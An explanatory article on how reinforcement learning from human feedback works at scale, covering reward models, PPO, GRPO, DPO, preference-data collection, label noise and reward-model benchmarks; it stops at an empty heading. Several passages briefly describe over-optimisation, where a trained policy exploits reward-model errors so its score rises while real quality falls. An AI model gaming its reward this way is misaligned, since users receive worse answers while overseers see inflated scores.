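# What makes RLHF work at scale: data, reward infrastructure, calibration and compute

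## How reinforcement learning from human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write answers that people rate highly. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict their choices and outputs a score, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. RLHF comes late in training, after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. A pretrained model is good at continuing text but does not reliably answer questions. Given a question about the capital of France, it may continue with the same question about Germany and Italy.

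Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats the 2017 work of Christiano and colleagues, who trained agents on Atari games from people's choices between stretches of play, as the primary reference for the method. Stiennon and colleagues applied the method to summarising text in 2020. Most later work copies OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). InstructGPT was trained largely on requests that customers had typed into OpenAI's interface. Labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. That result came from the whole pipeline, including ordinary training on example answers, and not from reinforcement learning alone. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, it said it had used the same methods, with slight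 differences in data collection.

The published recipe is short and a small laboratory can run it, but its results may differ from a frontier developer's. The two runs will differ in preference data, reward model quality, computing systems and amount of compute, and each difference can change the result. Narrow data makes the reward model unreliable on unfamiliar prompts. A poor reward model has errors that training can exploit. Software that computes slightly wrong probabilities distorts every update, and a short run may stop before either the gains or the damage appear. A published effect that a small run fails to reproduce may therefore still be real at scale, and identifying the cause of the failure takes some knowledge of what each part does.

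### From example answers to a reward model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developer trains the pretrained model to reproduce them. Training uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, but usually counts only the answer's tokens. The resulting model is the starting policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to possible actions, which here are answers. The developer also keeps a frozen copy of this model, called the reference model, for later. SFT is limited because each example shows one acceptable answer, but not which of two decent answers is better or what to avoid.

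The policy answers the same prompt more than once, and a labeller marks the better answer. Two answers labelled this way form a preference pair. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairs. Lambert recounts that shuffling these overlapping pairs through the dataset made the reward model overfit. The team instead kept each prompt's pairs in one batch and averaged their losses. Ouyang and colleagues write that they aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of "human values".

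The reward model learns from these pairs to stand in for the labeller. Developers commonly start from the SFT model and add a small layer that turns its internal state into a single number. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) describes an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarisation pipeline that reads this number only at the token marking the end of the answer. In one example, the number is 0.65 at that token and −4.87 at the first token. A bug that shifts the reading by a few positions would corrupt the reward without crashing the program.

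The training objective comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, the reward model $r$ implies the preference probability

$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and the loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of that probability:

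$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If a reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4, the gap is 0.8. Since $e^{-0.8}$ is about 0.45, the implied probability of the labeller's choice is 1/1.45, or 0.69, and the loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the same scores would have given a probability of 0.31 and a loss of 1.17. Training lowers the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's, and the gradient on the scores is largest for pairs that the model gets badly wrong.

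The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same 0.69, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. The 0.69 is a prediction that people would choose the first answer about 69 times in 100, which we can check against people's actual choices.

### Scoring answers and updating the policy

The labellers take no further part from here on. The developer takes a new set of prompts, the current policy writes answers to them (called rollouts), and the reward model scores each one. Answers cut off by the length limit are a known problem because the reward model has not learned to judge them, so their scores become unpredictable. The usual fix is to skip the reward model for unfinished answers and assign a penalty instead.

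The reward model is only a stand-in for people, and its scores grow less trustworthy as the policy moves away from the kind of answer that labellers compared. Push hard enough and the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which is over-optimisation. The standard objective therefore includes a charge for distance from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

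Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the reference model's. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Software can estimate the divergence from one sampled answer as the log of the ratio of the policy's probability of writing that answer to the reference model's.

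Suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and training has made the answer that scored 1.2 about 400 times likelier than it was under the reference model. The natural logarithm of 400 is about 6, so the penalty is 0.3 and the reward drops from 1.2 to 0.9. If the answer that scored 0.4 has become only 2.7 times likelier, the logarithm is about 1 and its reward drops to 0.35, so the first answer still ranks higher. With $\beta = 0.2$ and the same changes in likelihood, the first answer's reward falls to 0 and the second's to 0.2, so the second ranks higher. Two laboratories with identical reward models can therefore train towards different answers if they choose different values of $\beta$.

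The update itself has a simple core. For each answer the algorithm estimates an advantage $A$, which is how much better the answer did than expected, and changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in proportion to

$$A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes the answer more likely. A positive advantage $A$ moves the parameters in that direction, and a negative one moves them in the opposite direction. The algorithms differ mostly in how they estimate $A$ and how they keep a single step from going too far.

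Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, trains an additional network, the value network, to predict at every token how much reward is still to come. The advantage measures how the reward compares with that prediction, so different tokens in one answer can receive different credit. PPO also tracks the ratio of a token's current probability under the policy to its probability when the policy wrote the answer. Once an update has moved the ratio past a limit in the desired direction (for example, above 1.2 for a good token or below 0.8 for a bad one), that token stops contributing to the gradient. The ratio has to start at exactly 1, so Huang and colleagues switched off dropout, which disables random parts of a network during training and would change the ratio. PPO needs a lot of memory because the policy, reference model, reward model and value network are all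 language models.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced, does not use the value network. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four answers with scores of 1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and −0.1 have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.5, so their advantages are roughly 1.2, −0.4, 0.6 and −1.4. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage. GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the ratio. Its standard version adds the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, whereas PPO subtracts it from the reward.

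Lambert thinks PPO's limit on the probability ratio between the new and old policies matters far less for fine-tuning a language model than for training an agent from scratch. The KL penalty already restrains the policy, and many runs take only one gradient step per batch, in which case the limit never takes effect. Model size also matters. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open Tülu 3 models with four PPO updates per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable. Developers of very large mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, found per-token ratios so erratic that they wrote new algorithms. GSPO computes a single ratio for the whole answer, while CISPO caps the ratio but lets every token keep contributing. Lambert expects these algorithms to help less in small academic experiments, so a small laboratory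 could reasonably conclude that they are pointless and be wrong about very large models.

The cycle can then repeat. Ouyang and colleagues describe collecting new comparisons of outputs from the best current policy, then using them to train a new reward model and a new policy, although most of their comparisons used outputs from the SFT models.

### Best-of-N and direct preference optimisation

Best-of-N uses the reward model without reinforcement learning. The policy generates N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights don't change, so every prompt requires extra compute. At N = 16, the system generates sixteen answers to deliver one. Because the result depends only on the reward model and the starting policy, it can help a laboratory check whether a disappointing PPO run went wrong in the policy updates. Rejection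 sampling, a closely related method, fine-tunes the policy on the highest-scoring answers, which moves the extra compute into training.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model and trains on the preference pairs directly. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective is known exactly: it is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley-Terry loss then becomes a loss on the policy:

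$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, a policy that has raised the chosen answer's log-probability by 5 and lowered the rejected one's by 3 has a gap of 0.8, which gives the same probability of 0.69 and loss of 0.37 as before. But lowering the chosen answer's log-probability by 2 and the rejected one's by 10 also gives 0.8. The loss depends only on the gap, so it can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less likely. DPO needs little compute and is much easier to get working than PPO, which is why so many open models use it. Its pairs are normally fixed in advance, so the policy gets no feedback on the new answers it learns to write during training.

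### Preference rewards and verifiable rewards

Much of the recent work on reinforcement learning for language models replaces the reward model with an automatic check. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with the known answer, or runs code against software tests. The reward, called a verifiable reward, is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. No such check exists for whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, so for tasks like that the developer still needs a model of what people like.

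Carrying results between verifiable rewards and learned reward models is risky, even though the same algorithms run on both. A verifiable reward closely matches the goal, although a program can still pass its three tests and fail on a fourth input. Over-optimisation is therefore less of a concern, and Lambert reports that many teams have removed the KL penalty, partly to let the policy explore more during longer runs. They also train on the same problems hundreds or thousands of times. Neither practice is as well justified with a learned reward model, whose errors remain however long the run lasts.

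With pass/fail grading, if all of a group's answers pass or all fail, GRPO's advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Developers therefore often select problems that the starting policy solves between 20% and 80% of the time. A reward model, by contrast, almost never gives two answers exactly the same score. Four answers with scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50 may be equally good to any human reader, but dividing by their tiny standard deviation gives advantages of 0, 1.4, −1.4 and 0. These are as large as the advantages for answers that really differ, so noise in the reward model can affect the update as much as a real difference in quality.

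Growth in answer length can mean opposite things depending on the type of reward. In early RLHF systems, answers grew longer with only marginal gains in preference rankings, and researchers treated this as a bias. In training on verifiable rewards, longer answers go with better results because the model works through more steps before it answers. Steady improvement with compute on maths problems doesn't show whether a preference run of the same size would keep improving or start exploiting its reward model.

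Finished models usually combine preference training with verifiable rewards, which makes it even harder to tell what each contributes. The Tülu 3 team trained on preference pairs and then ran a smaller stage with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 mainly on verifiable rewards and added preference reward models in the last stage. Several developers now train separate specialist models, some with extensive reinforcement learning, and merge their skills into a single model. A benchmark gain for such a model is weak evidence about human feedback unless the developer reports each stage separately. OpenAI and Anthropic have not published their full recipes for ChatGPT and Claude.

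## Preference data: how much is collected and how

Some developers report the size of a preference dataset in prompts and others in pairs. The largest recent total consists mostly of pairs that no person checked. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, all made by hired labellers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report 33,000 reward-model training prompts with four to nine ranked answers each, which gives between roughly 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

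Counting all 36 pairs in a ranking of nine answers as separate comparisons overstates how much information the labeller provided, because some pairs follow from others. If a labeller puts answer A above B and B above C, comparing A with C adds nothing. Nine answers have 362,880 possible orders, so a full ranking carries at most log₂(362,880), or about 18.5 bits, while 36 independent comparisons could carry 36 bits.

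*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes Anthropic's early dataset, which has about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness, typically four per conversation. *Llama 2* (Meta, 2023) lists more than 1.4 million comparisons made by Meta's own annotators. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) describes a dataset of 40 million pairs from public sources, but people fully verified fewer than 500,000 of them. In the table, the InstructGPT pair count and the Anthropic conversation count are estimates from the published numbers.

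| Year | Dataset | Prompts | Pairs | Pairs with a human label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | OpenAI summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | From a pool of 123,169 Reddit posts | 64,832 | All |
| 2022 | InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | 33,000 | 200,000 to 1.2 million | All, as rankings |
| 2022 | Anthropic helpful-harmless (Bai and colleagues) | About 40,000 conversations | 162,000 | All |
| 2023 | Meta's own data (*Llama 2*) | About one per pair | 1,418,091 | All |
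| 2025 | SynPref-40M (Liu and colleagues) | From over 40 public sources | 40 million, of which 26 million kept | Under 500,000 verified |

Even the pair counts are not fully comparable. Meta counts 176,625 comparisons in OpenAI's summary data, nearly three times the number Stiennon and colleagues report. Examples also differ in length, averaging 3.9 turns and about 800 tokens in Meta's data, compared with 3.0 turns and 250 tokens in Anthropic's helpfulness data.

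Companies with a popular product can also collect votes from their users, and some use these votes directly as a reward. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes a public site where visitors compare answers from two models. By January 2024, the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people.

Much less is public about current commercial models. Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and says the balance between human and AI labels in the latest models is unknown. In 2024 he estimated in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Meta had spent at least $10 million to $20 million on preference data, a rough figure based on the Llama 2 numbers and on rumours. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal about alignment data, describes how Meta used its Llama 2 comparisons but reports no related information in follow-up work.

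### Why developers collect in rounds

A reward model learns only the distinctions that its comparison pairs contain. For example, an early policy might often ignore half of a two-part question. Labellers will mostly pick the answer that covers both parts, and the reward model will learn to prefer it too. After some training, the policy covers both parts nearly every time, and its answers now differ in whether the second part is correct. The old pairs contain little information about that, so the reward model is close to guessing when it scores the new answers.

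Meta's researchers give this reason for collecting new comparisons from the latest chat model before each tuning round. Every week, annotators wrote prompts and chose between answers from two variants of the model, sampled at different temperatures (a setting that controls randomness) to make the answers more varied. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection, from which Meta trained five successive RLHF versions.

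Fresh data worked best when added to older data. Meta at first trained each version of Llama 2 only on answers from the previous version, and the third version became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best answers from all earlier versions fixed this, although Meta gives no figures. Meta also kept public preference pairs in the reward model's training data, even though Llama 2 had not written those answers, because it saw no harm from them.

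Anthropic's dataset grew in a similar way. The first comparisons used a model with no preference training. For the next batch, workers compared answers chosen by best-of-N, usually with N = 16. The last 22,000 comparisons came from RLHF models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. Bai and colleagues warn that the workers probably also improved during the project, so it is harder to tell how much the fresher data contributed to later gains.

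In Interconnects, Lambert counts six rounds of preference training for Llama 3.1, five for Llama 2 and four for NVIDIA's Nemotron. Lambert thinks developers train in rounds largely for practical reasons, since data vendors deliver in batches and a small training run shows early whether the project is on track. These counts don't show how many rounds are best, and nobody has established where further rounds stop helping.

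A typical small contract, in his account, costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks. The buyer uses the first batches to sort out the instructions and can expect to throw away more of them than of later batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. Vendors book their workers weeks ahead, so a buyer whose training code isn't ready can't simply postpone and ends up paying for comparisons between answers from a model it doesn't trust.

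Most small laboratories skip collection and download a fixed dataset of another model's answers. Almost all of Anthropic's comparisons involve answers from models with 52 billion parameters. When Bai and colleagues trained much smaller policies against reward models built on this data, some runs became unstable, probably because the small models' answers were unlike any in the pairs. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved, so training can work despite the mismatch. But Lambert recalls that his former team at Hugging Face, working on a small paid contract, tried to transfer preference data from one model to another and failed. A weak result from downloaded pairs may therefore come from the mismatch rather than the training method.

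### Instructions, agreement and noise

In an earlier OpenAI project, labellers had been happy with summaries that the researchers thought were poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues trained every labeller, answered questions in a shared chat room and monitored agreement throughout. Labellers agreed with researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%). Collecting the training set this way took thousands of labeller hours.

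For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test of sensitivity to the preferences of different groups and skill at spotting harmful text. These labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening did not select for agreement. OpenAI told labellers to put helpfulness first when making training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the reward model learned a somewhat different standard from the one used in testing.

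Anthropic instead mostly let workers use their own idea of helpful and harmful. It chose them by how well they wrote, on the theory that people who hold interesting conversations also judge answers well. Early on, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data. These workers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time. They often preferred answers with web links that didn't work, even though Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful. The company had hoped that a large and varied dataset would make up for less checking.

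A simple model shows how much more data that takes. Treat each label as a report of which answer is really better, right with probability $p$ and otherwise wrong at random. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, the label carries

$$I(p) = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. A perfect label carries 1 bit and a coin flip carries 0. At $p = 0.7$ the result is about 0.12 bits, and at $p = 0.9$ it is about 0.53. A developer would need about four and a half of the noisier labels to match one of the better ones, so a checking procedure that raises accuracy from 70% to 90% is worth the money even if it quadruples the price of a label.

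Two labellers can agree because both are wrong, so their agreement rate differs from $p$, the probability that a labeller is right. If they err independently and equally often, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6% therefore implies that each labeller is right about 84% of the time, and Anthropic's 63% implies about 75%. By this rough estimate, an Anthropic label carried a little over half as much information as an InstructGPT one.

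The same arithmetic is a reason to label new pairs instead of asking several people about the same one. Five labels that are each 70% accurate carry a total of 0.59 bits if each is for a different pair. If all five are for the same pair, their majority vote is right 84% of the time and carries 0.36 bits.

In practice, much of the disagreement falls on close pairs, where the two answers are similar in quality. Meta asked annotators how strongly they preferred the chosen answer. On its helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model matched 80.7% of choices marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or unsure. Human annotators also agreed with each other less on similar answers. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest stated preference for a similar reason. Later rounds of training make the problem worse, because a policy that has learned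 to write consistently good answers produces more close pairs.

Some disagreement between labelers reflects different preferences rather than error. If 70% of people like short answers and 30% like long ones, collecting more labels will only measure the split more precisely. In early experiments, Liu and colleagues found that mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on irrelevant cues such as formatting. They left these results out of their main analysis because they had not studied them enough.

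### Skywork-Reward-V2: from human checks to millions of pairs

Liu and colleagues, at the Chinese developer Skywork AI, asked whether careful checking could make the large amount of preference data already on the web usable. More than 99% of the pairs they gathered contained text written by models. The team began with 80,000 pairs from an earlier Skywork dataset. For each pair, language models wrote a short description that included the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should do.

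Human annotators then checked labels under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could consult leading AI models but had to make the final decision themselves. The human-verified pairs formed a "gold" set, and pairs labelled by language models formed a "silver" set. The first stage repeated the following loop eight times:

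1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs and test it on the gold pairs.
2. Find the gold pairs that it gets wrong or is unsure about, and retrieve similar pairs from the unchecked pool. If the reward model gives the human-preferred answer a probability $p$ of winning, the system retrieves eight similar pairs when $p \le 0.5$ and $8(1-p)$, rounded up, when $p$ is higher. A pair with $p = 0.6$ brings in four new ones and a pair with $p = 0.95$ brings in one.
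3. Show several language models each new pair together with similar human-verified examples. Each model judges the pair repeatedly, and the system combines their votes into a silver label. Human annotators add more gold pairs.

This produced roughly a million pairs. The second stage used no new human labels and covered tens of millions. A pair stayed in if the best first-stage reward model ranked its answers in the same order as the original label. Otherwise, language models judged the pair, again with human-verified examples for reference. The team also trained a separate reward model on the gold pairs alone. As a further filter, the team kept pairs whose original label agreed with this gold reward model and with either the language models or the best first-stage reward model. About 26 million pairs remained. In a human check, reviewers agreed with 86% of the original labels that the two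 reward models together kept.

The ablations (experiments that remove one part of a system at a time) are more informative than the dataset's reported size. The scores below are averages over reward-model benchmarks, using an early version of the data.

| Training data | At the start | After eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by reward model and language models, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
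| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Same, with rejected labels reversed and added back | 73.0 | 83.0 |

A reward model trained on the seed data plus 12 million unchecked pairs did no better than one trained on the seed data alone. With about 290,000 curated pairs, 1.8% of the early 16-million-pair version, an 8-billion-parameter reward model outperformed the best previous open model, which had 70 billion parameters. A reward model trained on all the public datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly below the 69.4 from the best single dataset. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, a recent set of human-labelled pairs, reached 68.2 by itself.

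However, human labels were not always better. A set of 100,000 votes from Chatbot Arena gave the best result of any public dataset at predicting other Arena votes, but averaged only 61.7 across all benchmarks. In the annotation experiment, most of the benefit of human curation came from giving people guidance and tools. Labels from people who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4. With the written descriptions, the score reached 72.1, and with the full protocol, including search and AI tools, it reached 74.2. The three sets of pairs differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment, so the first gain could be chance.

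These are mainly benchmark results, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that most of the benchmarks have synthetic or automatically generated labels. They also tested the reward models in reinforcement learning. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 33.2 on four chat benchmarks after supervised fine-tuning. Training it further against an older Skywork reward model lowered the average to 31.6, while using the new 8-billion-parameter reward model instead raised it to 40.9. The better reward model therefore produced a better policy, at least on these tests. Most of the data covers tasks with clear answers (about three-quarters of pairs are classed as objective), so the recipe may work less well for questions of taste.

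### AI labels in place of human ones

Fewer than 20 annotators worked on the Skywork data, at 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months. That suggests a total of around 100,000, well inside the stated ceiling of 500,000. Each pair took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost $0.10 to $0.70. For planning, Liu and colleagues assume $0.50 for a human label, $0.05 for an AI label guided by human examples and $0.01 for automatic filtering. At those prices, $25,000 buys 50,000 human labels or 500,000 guided AI labels. (Their sample budget of $50,000 tries to buy both and then several million filtered pairs as well, which it can't cover.)

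The cheaper labels would be the better choice if they were as good as the more expensive ones. Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold pairs in several ways and measured agreement with the original labels.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
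| Same, with similar human-verified examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

Language models alone did worst, particularly on subjective pairs. The comparison favours the combined methods, though, because the reference labels came from people who had used AI tools under the same protocol. People without those tools may have disagreed with the reference because they made mistakes or weren't following the same guidance. In a separate test, filtering by language models alone raised the reward model's score by only 0.1 points, and giving them retrieved human-verified examples added another 0.9.

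AI judges are already strong on questions that have a right answer. Liu and colleagues combined all the language models from their pipeline into one judge and compared it with their best reward model. The combined judge scored higher on both benchmarks that test correctness, with 87.8 against 83.4 on one, and lower on the other five, which mostly involve more subjective choices. The researchers also found AI models more efficient and reliable than their annotators for maths and code. The annotators weren't experts in every kind of problem, and hiring experts would have cost much more.

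AI labels can be very consistent and still be wrong in the same direction. If a judge slightly favors long answers, collecting more labels from it will repeat that bias, and a reward model will learn it as if it were a human preference. The calculation of bits per label doesn't apply here because it assumes independent errors. Liu and colleagues saw strong biases that differed between models, so they shuffled the order of the answers and combined votes from several models. This helps with biases that the models don't share, but not with a preference that all of them learned from similar training data.

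Human labelers share biases too. Lambert lists a preference for flattery, length and certain formatting, and a tendency to give too much weight to the opening of an answer. Human labels are still useful because the reward model is supposed to predict human preferences, and a modest number of carefully checked labels can show where an AI judge departs from those preferences.

It is hard to say how far this balance has shifted. Liu and colleagues found that AI filtering alone barely helps, but that result applies to the judges they used, in 2025 or earlier. They could not afford to label at full scale with the newest reasoning models, and they leave open whether stronger judges could do the job alone. According to Lambert, many new teams already use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model because of cost, and collect no human data.

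### Whether any open model has fully open human data

Lambert claims that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Several projects meet part of that description. Stiennon and colleagues published their comparisons, code for running their 1.3-billion-parameter models, and a detailed account of their labelling. But the code did not cover their 6.7-billion-parameter model, and all of these models were built to summarise. Anthropic's comparisons are public, and Bai and colleagues explain how workers made them, but Anthropic kept the models closed.

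Open Assistant fits the claim least well. The project's OASST1 dataset contains more than 10,000 human-annotated conversations, and *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses it as a source of prompts. Meta also tested a public Open Assistant reward model in 2023. The claim is probably too strong if it covers older and smaller projects.

Recent projects tend to miss one of Lambert's conditions. The Allen Institute for AI has published the preference data for its Tülu 3 models, but language models supplied the labels. Skywork released its reward models and described its protocol, but it lists only collecting and curating the 40 million pairs among its contributions, not releasing them. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of human preference data for models, but doesn't explain which part of his standard it fails. His claim is most convincing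 for recent general-purpose chat models that depend on large amounts of purchased human data. Their developers may be unable to share this data because vendors' standard contracts often forbid buyers from releasing it.

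## How reward models improve with size and data, and where they fail

In standard RLHF, preference pairs affect the policy only through the reward model, so a distinction the reward model fails to learn never affects the policy. The reward model is a language model whose output layer, which gave a probability for every token, is replaced with a small layer that gives one number. The other layers stay, so the reward model starts with what the language model had learned about subjects such as chemistry or Python.

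### Accuracy on held-out pairs and on RewardBench 2

To test a reward model, developers usually set some preference pairs aside before training and measure how often the model gives the preferred answer the higher score. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, and even a perfect model would score below 100% because some labels are wrong. If each InstructGPT labeller was right about 84% of the time, as estimated earlier, a perfect reward model would match only about 84% of their labels. Accuracy also ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, so a lead of 0.01 counts the same as a lead of 3. Many researchers therefore also report the Bradley-Terry loss on the held-out pairs, which is ln 2, or about 0.693, for a model that gives each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

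Held-out pairs normally come from the same source as the training pairs, so testing on them reveals little about how a reward model performs on unfamiliar prompts. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,865 test prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had typed into chatbots. In most of the tests, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A reward model that ranks any single pair correctly 90% of the time would pass only 73% of such tests (0.9³) if its errors were independent.

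Five of the six domains cover factual accuracy, precise instructions ("Answer without the letter u"), maths, safety and keeping to the question. The sixth, called Ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers' scores should exceed the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scored "red" far above "green" would push the policy towards one colour even though both are correct.

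| Scorer (mid-2025) | Average | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 8B | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 70B | 76.1 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 88.4 | 86.5 | 88.3 |
| Allen Institute, Llama 3.1 8B | 72.8 | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 |

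The 70-billion-parameter model beats the 8-billion-parameter one by only 3.3 points on average and scores lower in three domains. The Skywork model, trained on heavily checked data, beats both. The choice of underlying language model can also matter more than size. In maths, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 Instruct outscored the 70-billion-parameter ones built on Llama. Malik and colleagues found that combining two good preference datasets worked better than using either one alone, whichever language model they started from. Eight of their 18 best reward models were trained for two passes over the data, although many developers stop after one for fear of overfitting.

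### What accuracy predicts about the trained policy

Benchmark scores predict best-of-N performance well. Malik and colleagues had one policy write 16 answers to each prompt and had 113 reward models choose among them. Across seven tasks, the correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. But six of the seven tasks have automatically checkable answers, so this result is stronger evidence about spotting correct answers than about predicting taste.

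The relationship was much weaker for PPO. The team trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy against 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a DPO model trained on the same preference data reached 60.3. Very weak reward models produced worse policies, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality, close to the DPO result. Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. These came from a different line of models than the policy (a Llama Instruct reward model with a Tülu policy, for example), and changing the KL penalty did not fix this. A mismatch between the reward model's training prompts and the PPO prompts also hurt. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from the same line of models as their policy, instead of downloading the finished model.

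An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), reports that among the top reward models of the time, those with higher scores on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results after RLHF. One possible reason is that accuracy doesn't measure how spread out the scores are. Malik and colleagues cite a finding from *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) that the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers also matters. A reward model could rank every pair correctly while scoring all the answers within 0.01 of each other. Each update would then be tiny unless the algorithm rescales the scores, as GRPO does.

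*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found that more accurate reward models can train worse policies for creative writing. It compared language-model judges that give a verdict immediately with judges that reason first. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the preferences treated as correct in both training and evaluation. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the judges trained policies by online DPO, in which the policy keeps writing new pairs of responses, the immediate judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched settings. Further training also raised one reasoning judge's accuracy from 79.2% to 82.3%, but the later version trained a worse policy.

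The reversal may come partly from how the study measured quality. The 32-billion-parameter judge also answers immediately, so it may share preferences with the immediate judges. When a different model compared the best outputs from two of the settings, it preferred the immediate judges' policies in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to even. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, a developer choosing between two reward models has good reason to train a policy briefly with each.

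### WorldPM: 15 million pairs and three model sizes

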